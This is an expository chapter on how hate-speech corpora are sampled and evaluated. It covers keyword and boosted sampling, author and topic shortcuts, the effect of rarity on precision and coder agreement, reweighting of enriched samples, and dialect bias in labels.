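A random sample of tweets contains too few examples of hate speech to train a classifier, the same problem Wulczyn and colleagues had with personal attacks on Wikipedia. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the label. They initially paid each crowd worker 5 cents for every ten tweets, or 2.5 cents per tweet with five workers labelling each one. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need 100,000 tweets to include 1,000 hateful ones, and labelling it would cost $2,500. At 0.1%, it would need a million tweets and cost $25,000.

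Corpus builders therefore look where they expect to find hate. They search for keywords, collect posts from particular accounts, or use boosted sampling, which adds posts that a program flags as probably abusive to a random sample. Each method affects which hateful posts get into the corpus and, less obviously, which harmless ones do.

### Three Twitter corpora

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs against minorities. In the results they noted terms that often came up in hateful tweets, and a few users who posted a lot of them. Some of their 17 final search terms were slurs. Others were topics that attracted hostile comments, such as "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules, whose female contestants drew sexist tweets. The searches returned 136,052 tweets in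 two months, and Waseem and Hovy coded 16,914 of them. (Waseem now publishes as Zeerak Talat, the name under which Khurana and colleagues list this corpus.)

The two researchers labelled the tweets themselves, and a student of gender studies then reviewed the labels. The researchers report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84. But the student seems to have checked existing labels rather than labelled the tweets from scratch, so the figure does not show that independent coders would assign the same labels.

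Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They took a list of words and phrases that internet users had reported to the website Hatebase as hate speech, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them. They downloaded those users' timelines, which held 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers coded each sampled tweet.

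A majority of coders labelled only about 5% of the tweets collected with the list as hate speech, and coders agreed unanimously on that label for just 1.3%. The list included words like "bird" and "charlie", which people rarely use hatefully. The best classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The overall F1 is high because over three quarters of the tweets are in the "offensive" class, which is easier to recognise. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the model tended to miss hateful tweets without slurs or curse words, and recommended looking for training data that is hateful but doesn't contain particular keywords.

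Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and tweets in languages other than English. They drew about 70,000 tweets at random from the remainder to send to coders. Another 10,000 had to contain at least one offensive word and score as strongly negative in an automatic sentiment analysis. Pilot rounds with seven labels showed that coders confused "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the final version had four labels. The tweets were all in English, but 48% of the coders came from Venezuela, so they may have missed some slang and allusion.

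Boosting raised the share of "abusive" and "hateful" judgments. When Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones, almost half of all judgments used one of these two labels. They give a figure of about 4% for the random tweets, apparently as a share of the judgments on both sets together. If so, the two labels made up roughly 8% of judgments on random tweets and 90% on boosted ones, which fits the 18.5% they report for the whole corpus.

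| Corpus | How the researchers found the tweets | Coded tweets | Shares of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 17 search terms and some prolific users | 16,914 | sexist 20.0%, racist 11.7%, neither 68.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hatebase terms in the timelines of 33,458 users | 24,802 | hate speech 5.8%, offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8% |
| Founta and colleagues | random sample plus a boosted eighth | 80,000 | normal 59%, spam 22.5%, abusive 11%, hateful 7.5% |

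The shares for Davidson's corpus come from *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020). The shares for Founta's corpus are percentages of individual judgments. A later, larger release of that corpus has 99,996 tweets with one label each. Of these, 5.0% are labelled hateful and 27.2% abusive, according to *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers.

Two of the corpora also shrank. Waseem and Hovy, and at first Founta and colleagues, released only the tweet IDs, so later users had to download the texts from Twitter. By June 2020 Madukwe and colleagues could retrieve just 18,943 of Founta's 80,000 tweets. Twitter deletes tweets that break its rules, so hateful tweets are especially likely to be missing.

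### Learning the topic or the author

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the sample but isn't part of the construct. For example, a training set might contain 100 tweets with the word "commentator", 95 of them sexist, because the researchers searched for arguments about women commentating on football. The model would give "commentator" a large weight because the word predicts the label almost perfectly. This weight would also improve the test score, since the held-out tweets come from the same searches. But the classifier would then flag a tweet from outside the corpus saying that the commentator sounds as if he has a cold.

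An author can provide the same kind of shortcut. Somebody who posts hundreds of hateful tweets has favourite phrases, hashtags and targets. A random split puts some of those tweets in the training data and the rest in the test data. Even though the model isn't given usernames, it can learn to recognise the person's style and classify the test tweets correctly without learning what makes them hateful.

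Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found both shortcuts in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, at the time by far the most frequently used in the field. One author had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. To look for topics, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information with abuse:

PMI = log (share of tweets with the word that are abusive / share of all tweets that are abusive)

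A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label is zero when the word is equally frequent in abusive and other tweets, and rises as the word becomes more concentrated in abusive ones. In Founta's corpus, the ten words with the highest PMI were all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's corpus and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. When they deleted from the corpus 25 topic words that had no plausible connection with abuse, F1 on the corpus's own held-out tweets fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The football experiment is stronger evidence than this fall, which, as they point out, understates the problem because they looked for topic words only among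 the top hundred.

Waseem and Hovy noticed part of this problem. They mention a "sampling effect", with many of the sexist tweets coming from viewers of My Kitchen Rules, and they report that nine users wrote all the racist tweets. Later researchers often ignored the warning. Some gave their models information about each tweet's author and tested them only on this corpus, where knowing the author is almost enough to predict the label.

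### Scores with authors kept apart

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) examined how much tweet authorship contributed to the high scores reported on Waseem and Hovy's corpus. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, they re-ran two neural-network methods with published F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on that corpus. They first found errors in both methods that were unrelated to authorship.

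Badjatiya and others (2017) learned their numerical representations of words from the whole labelled corpus, including the test tweets and their labels. Agrawal and Awekar (2018) included each hateful tweet three times to balance the classes before they split the data. With 15% of the data held out, the chance that both other copies of a hateful test tweet also landed in the test set is about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). The remaining 98% or so of hateful test tweets had a copy in the training data, so the model could label them correctly from memory.

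Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, and in a separate experiment they also made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Test | Badjatiya and others | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, three classes | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Errors corrected, three classes | 0.731 | 0.796 |
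| No shared authors, two classes | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Trained on this corpus, tested on another, two classes | 0.475 | 0.472 |

The fall from the first row to the second is due to the errors alone. The further fall in the third row is mostly due to dividing the data by author, but its exact size means little, because Arango and colleagues merged "racist" and "sexist" into one class for that test and averaged results over only three ways of dividing the authors. They also kept at least 85% of each class in the training data, so the person who wrote nearly all the racist tweets and the one who wrote 44% of the sexist ones must have been in the training data every time. The models then found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets by the people in the test set.

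The same article describes a hypothetical rule based only on authorship, which labels everything by the first of these two users as racist, everything by the second as sexist and everything else as harmless. The rule would label about 88% of the corpus correctly, and Arango and colleagues give its F1 as 0.87.

They also tried to fix the problem by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's corpus. They then tested again on the other corpus, which contains tweets about women and immigrants. With half as much training data, F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one method and 0.62 for the other. These scores overstate the improvement because 42% of the tweets in that test corpus are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59. Flagging every tweet would not inflate macro F1, which rose only from 0.47 to 0.52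 and 0.54. Because they capped tweets per user and added new hateful tweets at the same time, the experiment cannot show which change helped.

### Searching without keywords

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, borrowed pooling, a method used to evaluate search engines. They trained five kinds of model on each of five older corpora, including Waseem and Hovy's and Davidson's, and used every resulting classifier to score every tweet in a large random collection. A tweet entered the pool if at least one classifier scored it above a threshold. The team drew tweets for coding from the pool at random, after finding that coding only the highest-scoring tweets turned up less varied hate.

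Of the nearly 5,000 tweets in the final set, 14.1% were hateful, and no small group of authors dominated the set. To measure how far the search had reached beyond familiar vocabulary, Rahman and colleagues divided the number of hateful tweets without a known hate word by the number with one. This ratio was 14.6%, against 10.4% for Founta's corpus, which means that about 13 in 100 hateful tweets had no known hate word, compared with 9 in 100 in Founta's.

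They give Waseem and Hovy's corpus a score of zero on the same measure, as they do every corpus built by keyword search. That can't be right, because the search terms for this corpus included the name of a cooking show. Wiegand and colleagues, using a different word list, found that only 44% of the abusive tweets in the corpus contained an abusive word. Searching for topic keywords can find a lot of hate that contains no slurs, but a model trained on the results also learns to associate the topic with hate.

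Rahman and colleagues also report a dramatic drop in accuracy for existing detection models. They retrained three models on four fifths of the new corpus and tested them on the rest. F1 was between 0.35 and 0.48 for hateful tweets that contained a hate word, and between 0.09 and 0.27 for those that did not. However, the test set had only 15 hateful tweets without a hate word, and the three models found one, two and four of them.

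Sampling is only one possible reason for the low scores. Chance-corrected agreement between coders was 0.16, so much of what the models failed to predict may have been noise in the labels. The definition was also broad, and one of the tweets the article quotes as hateful is a joke about Republicans failing to get anything done. The study shows that pooling widens the range of texts coders see, but it can't separate the effect of that wider range from the effects of unreliable labels and a different construct.

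### Collection in 2025 and 2026

Keyword search has remained common despite these criticisms. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets in 36 languages. Of these, 73 were collected by keyword search, 26 from pages or forums where the builders expected hate, and 25 by following particular users. Only seven were collected by selecting posts on a model's score. Some of those seven used Perspective, so their coders never saw the hateful posts that Perspective scored low. The builders of 47 datasets combined methods. Since most of the datasets are from before 2023, the survey describes the data available to researchers better than it describes how they collect data now.

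Two corpora from 2026 combine old and new collection methods. For *MexHat* (2026), a corpus of Mexican Spanish videos, researchers searched YouTube with lists of offensive terms, looked for videos similar to those they had found, and picked out channels likely to contain hate speech. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence in Africa and the Levant, local organisations ran tiplines where people could forward abusive messages. Some regions sent in few messages, so the team added tweets found with keywords the organisations supplied.

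*ParsHate* (2026) selected 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022, half of them by dividing a classifier's range of scores into ten equal bands and drawing 50 tweets from each. This brings in hateful tweets that the classifier scored low, which a search for high scores would miss. But those tweets need more weight in any estimate of prevalence. If 90% of all tweets fall in the lowest band and one of the 50 drawn from it is hateful, that tweet represents 1.8% of all tweets.

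### When an enriched sample is good enough

Supporters of enrichment argue that a classifier can't learn a category from a handful of examples. Madukwe and colleagues argue against training on naturally imbalanced data, and cite a 2019 study by Swamy and others in which models generalised better when more of their training examples were positive. Founta and colleagues say that without the boosted part their corpus would have contained too little abuse to be useful.

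Wiegand and colleagues, who criticise biased sampling, provide some of the best evidence for this defence. A classifier trained on Founta's tweets had an F1 of 0.85 on a boosted sample of Wikipedia comments, and one trained on the comments had 0.86 on the tweets. Both were only slightly below the scores within each corpus. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's corpus scored 0.61 on both, though differences in the corpora's definitions probably account for some of the gap. So enrichment doesn't have to ruin a classifier. But about three quarters of the abusive posts in the two boosted corpora contain an explicitly abusive word, so the result may not extend to abuse without such words.

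In principle, enrichment changes nothing but the base rate if the extra hateful posts are a random draw from all hateful posts, and the harmless ones a random draw from all harmless posts. A developer who knows the prevalence on the platform can then correct the classifier's probabilities:

odds on the platform = odds in the sample × (odds of hate on the platform / odds of hate in the sample)

The earlier example of a Perspective score of 0.9 used the same correction. Keyword searches violate the condition because they select hateful posts by their wording, and adjusting the base rate cannot recover the kinds of hate that the keyword list missed.

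A team can make the harmless posts resemble the hateful ones in everything except hatefulness. Waseem and Hovy defended their method by noting that their searches also returned innocuous tweets with the same words, such as one arguing that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. This works for "muslims" if the corpus has enough such tweets, but it failed for "commentator". Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the overrepresented words, much as Jigsaw did with identity terms, though they warn that this would not remove every bias from Waseem and Hovy's corpus. Limiting the number of posts per author, and keeping each author's posts in either the training set or the test set, deals with the other shortcut, which is recognising authors instead of hate speech.

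The test data also has to include a random sample, however the training data was sampled. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) coded YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria for whether they refer to gender. For each country they took 1,500 comments by keyword, 1,500 at random and 200 that matched no keyword, and recorded how each was selected. Two thirds of the keyword comments referred to gender, compared with 24% to 35% of the random ones. Koch and colleagues estimated prevalence from the random comments alone.

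Labelling a random sample is practical for a topic that comes up in three comments out of ten. If only 1% of comments are hateful, a random sample of 1,500 would contain about 15 hateful ones. A classifier that found 12 of them would have a measured recall of 0.80, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.93.

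## A random day of tweets compared with research corpora

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) coded 240,000 tweets from a single day for *HATEDAY*, to get a random sample with enough hateful posts for testing classifiers. The classifiers scored far lower on these tweets than on research corpora, and the researchers concluded that such corpora greatly overstate how well the classifiers work in practice. But some of the drop is expected simply because hate is rarer in the random sample, even if a classifier is just as good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

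### Coding one day of Twitter

The tweets come from an archive of all public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million in total. Tonneau and colleagues removed retweets and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). The country samples are less exact than the language samples because they inferred the country from the location on the user's profile, which many people leave blank or fill in with a joke.

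Three coders labelled every tweet in each sample as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label became the reference label. A hateful tweet attacks, abuses, threatens or promotes violence against people because of a characteristic such as gender or race. An offensive tweet contains insults or swearing but doesn't target people because of such a characteristic.

On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. Each sample had 20,000 tweets, but the Kenyan coders found only 31 hateful ones, so scores for individual languages and countries have wide margins of error. All the tweets come from one platform on one day, and a day with an election or a terrorist attack might give quite different results.

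### Scores on three kinds of test

Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five open hate-speech classifiers per language or country, choosing the most downloaded ones as of August 2024. They also tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to their definition of hate speech than its toxicity score. Finally, they prompted two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, to classify each tweet as hateful or not. The results cover tools that were publicly available in August 2024, so we can infer little from them about the models of 2026. Other researchers have tested some of those newer models on random posts from Bluesky, a similar network.

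The same models were also tested on a random tenth of the existing research corpora for each language or country, and on functional tests, which are short sentences written to check particular skills. Mean average precision across models, languages and countries was 9.4% on the random day of tweets, 40% on the research corpora and 87.2% on the functional tests.

These three averages have different baselines. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on the random day. On the functional tests it would score more than 50%, because most of the sentences are hateful. Perspective, which was the best model on the random day in most languages, shows how much the gap varies:

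| Language | Research corpora | Random day (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% (± 5.6) |
| English | 52.9% | 10.1% (± 3.5) |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% (± 6.0) |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% (± 4.4) |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% (± 5.9) |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% (± 6.9) |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% (± 6.2) |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4% | 6.5% (± 3.8) |

### What rarity does to precision

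Precision depends on the recall, the prevalence and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the formula:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The table compares its results on 20,000 posts from a balanced test set and 20,000 from a random day.

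| Prevalence | Hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 200 | 98% |
| 0.7% | 140 | 126 | 397 | 24% |

The classifier finds the same share of hateful posts in both rows and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. Precision falls from 98% to 24% only because there are now 142 harmless posts for every hateful one. The drop is not a failure of validity, because neither the classifier nor the meaning of its labels has changed.

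If a platform automatically removed every post the classifier flagged, three in four removals would be mistakes. To reach even 50% precision at the same recall, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless post in 158. Human reviewers can cope with lower precision. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that covers more tweets from the same day, found that reviewers could catch about half of the hateful tweets by reading only the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. In the same study, GPT-5.1, a newer language model, reached high recall only at very low precision.

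Average precision also falls as positive cases become rarer, because it is an average of precisions. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, constructed two groups of cases in which the positives had the same distribution of scores in both groups, as did the negatives. Average precision was 0.918 when half the cases were positive and 0.463 when 5% were. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.934 in both groups.

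### How much of the gap is due to rarity

The 40% average precision on the research corpora isn't enough to calculate what the score would be at a prevalence of 0.7%, so the effect of prevalence can't be separated from the effect of the kinds of posts in each sample. Tonneau and colleagues report how many posts the merged corpora contain, but not what share of them are hateful. Even with that share, the result would depend on how each classifier ranks the posts.

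Suppose a corpus is 20% hateful, and two classifiers both have an average precision of 40% on it. The first ranks posts in a steady mix of two hateful to three harmless until it runs out of hateful posts. The second ranks 18% of the hateful posts above every harmless one and orders the rest at random. If the prevalence of hateful posts falls to 0.7%, but the kinds of hateful and harmless posts stay the same, the first classifier's average precision falls to about 2%, because far more harmless posts are now mixed in with the hateful ones. The second's falls only to about 19%, because 18% of the hateful posts still rank above every harmless one.

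The observed average of 9.4% lies between these figures, so rarity alone could explain the whole gap. The tweets from the random day may also have been harder or easier to classify than the research corpora.

The French tweets from the random day were probably easier for Perspective to classify than the French research corpora. Perspective scored 40.1% on the corpora and 37.7% on the random day. Researchers usually collect posts by keyword to get a larger share of hate than Twitter contains. If the French corpora do have a larger share, the rarity of hate on the random day should have made that day's score much lower. In that case, for the scores to be so close, Perspective must have separated hateful from harmless posts better on the random day, or that day's labels must have more closely matched what Perspective scores as an identity attack.

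Prevalence also complicates comparisons between countries. Perspective's average precision was 42.9% for India and 12.3% for the United States. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that research on India covers the kinds of hate found there better than research on the United States covers the kinds found in that country. But hate was also more than three times as common in the Indian sample (1.7% against 0.5%). If we treat the Indian score as the precision at a single threshold, the precision formula gives about 18% at the American prevalence. The true figure could be higher, since average precision covers many thresholds, but the difference in prevalence could account for up to 25 of the 31 points between the two countries.

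Researchers can separate the two influences if they have the whole precision-recall curve. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows how to calculate the false-positive rate at each level of recall and then recompute precision for any other prevalence. The area under the new curve is the average precision expected if only the prevalence changed. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes routinely reporting precision as if every test set had the same reference prevalence. If HateDay and the research corpora were compared in this way, any remaining difference would come from the posts and their labels.

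*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that the dependence on prevalence is generally undesirable when comparing models. Brabec and colleagues write that it can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers between a balanced test set and one where the category is rare. But Tonneau and colleagues wanted to know how well public models would work on Twitter, so the score at Twitter's own prevalence is the right one, though it is less suitable for showing why the models do badly.

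### Offensive posts, quoted hate and other targets

Like the earlier correction for prevalence, the precision formula works only if the datasets being compared contain the same kinds of hateful posts and the same kinds of harmless posts. Research corpora and random tweets differ in both.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of tweets that are offensive but not hateful, and 0.5% of neutral ones. In the corpus by Davidson and colleagues, about 82% of the non-hateful tweets are offensive, because the researchers searched for offensive words. The classifier would flag about 25% of the non-hateful tweets there. On a random day when 5% of the non-hateful tweets are offensive, it would flag only about 2%, because most tweets are neutral. But about three quarters of the false alarms that day would still be offensive tweets, and false alarms would far outnumber hateful tweets.

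Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, including those for English and the United States, these tweets outnumbered hateful ones in the top 50. Unlike the rarity of hateful tweets, this is evidence against validity, because a classifier that ranks swearing above a polite demand to expel a minority is partly measuring rudeness.

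Many of the neutral tweets that received high scores mentioned hate without expressing it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others would have been hateful with a few letters changed, such as one that described emigration as a catastrophe. A third group were replies that might have been hateful in context, but the coders did not see the posts being answered, so some of the reference labels may be wrong.

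Political hate was more common on the random day than in research corpora for two thirds of the languages and countries. In the German sample, 66% of the hateful tweets attacked political groups (one published example is "Greens are vermin"), and in the Indian sample 41% attacked religious groups. Political hate was also overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best classifiers failed to rank in their top 1%, while hate based on race or religion was mostly underrepresented.

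Differing definitions may partly explain this. Many definitions of hate speech don't protect political groups, and a classifier trained under one of them should not flag the tweet about the Greens. HateDay counts this as a miss. The classifier may be valid for the construct it was trained to detect but unsuitable for HateDay's.

The follow-up partly supports this explanation. Tonneau and colleagues applied Twitter's policy, which protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender but not political groups. The share of hateful tweets fell to 0.29% on average, and in English from 0.4% to 0.19%. This drop alone would have lowered Perspective's average precision for English, but it stayed about the same, at 11%. Perspective therefore seems to fit the narrower definition better. The evidence is weak, because the English sample contained only 58 hateful tweets. The first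 author had also checked every tweet that any coder called hateful, which may have made the labels more accurate.

Tonneau and colleagues measured how closely the targets covered by research datasets matched those in each sample. Average precision correlated with this match at 0.76, but its correlation with the number of labelled posts was not statistically significant. This suggests that collecting hate aimed at the relevant targets matters more than collecting a larger quantity. But there are only twelve samples, and average precision also depends on prevalence, as the comparison of India and the United States shows.

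### Agreement when the category is rare

In HateDay, all three coders gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets. Two of the three agreed on another 6.4%, and all three differed on 0.2%. This high agreement does not by itself establish reliability, because coders who marked every tweet neutral without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

The effect of rarity is easiest to see when the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders make mistakes independently, and each recognises 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the same rates as the classifier above.

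| | Half the tweets are hateful | 0.7% of the tweets are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets each coder flags | 46% | 2.6% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.110 | 0.040 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.497 | 0.051 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 96% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 | 0.21 |

In the right-hand column, alpha is 1 − 0.040 / 0.051, which gives 0.21 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Raw agreement rises from 89% to 96% because nearly all the tweets are harmless and neither coder flags them. Alpha falls because the coders disagree almost as often as they would if each had flagged 2.6% of the tweets at random.

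The low alpha describes the labels correctly, even though the coders are as good as before. By the same arithmetic as for the classifier, only 24% of the tweets that each coder flags are really hateful. Taking the majority of three such coders raises this to about 85%. A perfect classifier would still appear to miss about 15% of the tweets labelled hateful, because those tweets are not in fact hateful. This label noise is another possible reason for low scores on the random day, and it would be worse if the coders made the same mistakes.

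The 93.4% also combines three categories, so it doesn't show how well the coders agreed about hate. In a sample of 20,000 tweets with average figures, 140 would be hateful and the coders would disagree on 1,320. In the best case, all three coders labelled the 140 tweets hateful, and nearly all the disagreements were about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral. The exceptions are 40 tweets that got three different labels, one of which must have been "hateful". Alpha for hateful against everything else would then be 0.91. In a much worse case, each of the 140 got only two "hateful" votes and every other disagreement included one, which would give an alpha of 0.07.

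Tonneau and colleagues had their coders practise on sets of 100 posts until they reached an alpha of 0.7, and only then began the real coding. But the practice posts came from existing hate-speech datasets, where hate is usually much more common than on Twitter. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a test on a random sample of the data in question. The table shows why this matters, since the same coders could score 0.78 on the practice posts and 0.21 on the real ones.

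For the follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance, of 0.50 for the three categories together. The coders also marked scams, which are even rarer than what HateDay defines as hate. They agreed on more than 97% of the tweets, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across the languages. In an analysis of tweets whose final label was hateful, all three coders had chosen that label for 103, two for 151 and only one for 169. The coders had therefore disagreed on most of the hateful tweets in that analysis, even though they agreed on nearly everything else.

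### Reweighting an enriched test sample

A team that can't code 240,000 posts can code an enriched sample and correct for the enrichment, provided it knows each post's selection probability (its chance of entering the sample). The team weights each coded post by one divided by that probability. If it coded one in every 200 posts of some kind, each coded post of that kind represents 200 posts on the platform.

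Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts. An older program gives high scores to 2,000 of them and low scores to the other 98,000. A team randomly draws 500 high-scoring posts, so each has a weight of 4, and 490 low-scoring posts, so each has a weight of 200. Coders label all 990 posts, and the team tests a new classifier on them.

| Reference label and result | High-scoring posts (weight 4) | Low-scoring posts (weight 200) | Unweighted total | Estimate for the platform |
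|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Hateful, not flagged | 25 | 1 | 26 | 300 |
| Harmless, flagged | 150 | 2 | 152 | 1,000 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 225 | 487 | 712 | 98,300 |

In the raw sample, precision is 100 / 252 = 0.40 and recall is 100 / 126 = 0.79. The weighted counts give a precision of 400 / 1,400 = 0.29 and a recall of 400 / 700 = 0.57. The raw recall is too high because the sample contains few of the posts that the older program scored low, and the new classifier misses hateful posts of that kind. The weights also recover the prevalence, 700 in 100,000.

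This correction adjusts for prevalence and also restores the mixture of posts within each class. Putting the raw recall of 0.79 into the precision formula would give the wrong precision for the platform, even with the correct prevalence. In a simulation, *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) likewise found that weighted estimates of recall came closer to the population values than unweighted ones.

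Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, recommended making test sets as close to the true distribution as possible, and correcting precision where that is impractical. Two years later, in the paper that gives the precision formula, they and two colleagues revised this advice. They argued that matching the real prevalence is unnecessary and can be harmful, because it can leave too few positive examples to estimate recall. They instead recommended choosing the sample that gives the most precise estimates of recall and the false-positive rate.

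Enrichment can make the estimates more precise for the same amount of coding. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier for paragraphs about wages by drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. The estimates of recall centred on the correct value of 0.95, with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random samples. The paper also calculates F1 for each band and averages the results, weighted by band size, which is not the same as F1 for the whole population. In the example above, that method would give an F1 of about 0.01, while the weighted counts give 0.38. Precision, recall and F1 should all be calculated from the weighted counts.

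Even with the right formula, a few posts can dominate the recall estimate. The single hateful post among the 490 low-scoring ones stands for 200 posts. If there really are 200 hateful posts among the 98,000, a sample of 490 will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and the team will then estimate recall at 0.80 instead of 0.57. If the sample contains two that the classifier missed, the estimate drops to 0.44. A coder who mistakenly marks one harmless low-scoring post as hateful distorts the estimate in the same way. Coding more of the low-scoring posts would reduce the problem, but enrichment was meant to avoid that work. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) tries to reduce the labelling needed for rare categories by using the classifier's scores to decide which examples to label.

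Precision takes less labelling to estimate than recall. A team can take a random sample of a few hundred posts the classifier flagged and count how many are hateful. To estimate recall, it also has to find hateful posts the classifier missed, which are scattered among tens of thousands of harmless ones.

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of posts that had no chance of selection. The follow-up to HateDay includes a second sample in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to the likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes. About 67% of hateful tweets received none in that time, so they could not enter this sample, and Tonneau and colleagues used the random sample to describe hateful tweets as a whole. A keyword search similarly excludes every post that contains none of the keywords. Posts that users reported, or that researchers found by browsing, cannot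 be weighted either, because weighting divides by the probability of selection, which is unknown for these posts.

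## African American English and errors that coders share

Weighting can correct for how a team chose its posts, but not for systematic coder error, where coders all misread the same kind of post. A well-documented case involves African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people speak. It has its own grammar, and some words that are rude in other kinds of English are harmless in it. Speakers can say "I saw his ass yesterday" to mean "I saw him yesterday", without intending an insult. A coder who doesn't know the dialect may well mark the sentence as offensive.

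### Dialect and labels in the Twitter corpora

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two of the corpora described earlier, Davidson's (2017) and Founta's (2018). To estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, they used a model by Blodgett and others (2016), which had learned from 60 million tweets and census data which words are typical of areas with different racial make-ups. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson's corpus and at about 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta's, but hardly at all with "hate speech" in Davidson's (−0.06). Perspective's toxicity scores also rose with the estimate in both corpora, though Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot trace the service's biases to a source.

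Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each corpus and compared its errors on the two dialects. "White-aligned" tweets are written in the English typical of white Americans. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of tweets not labelled "offensive" (or "abusive" in Founta's corpus) that the classifier gave that label. "Wrongly cleared" is the share of tweets labelled anything other than "none" that the classifier marked as "none".

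| Corpus | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Davidson's | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Founta's | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Founta's | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

On Davidson's corpus, the classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets, yet it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. This was possible because so few of the dialect's tweets were labelled inoffensive. The classifier made mistakes on 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, so those without the "offensive" label can have been at most about 12% of the total (5.7 / 46.3). A program that called every tweet in the dialect offensive would therefore have been right at least about 88% of the time.

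The difference also appeared in another set of tweets, whose users had reported their own race. The classifier trained on Davidson's corpus rated tweets by African Americans as 20.0% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users.

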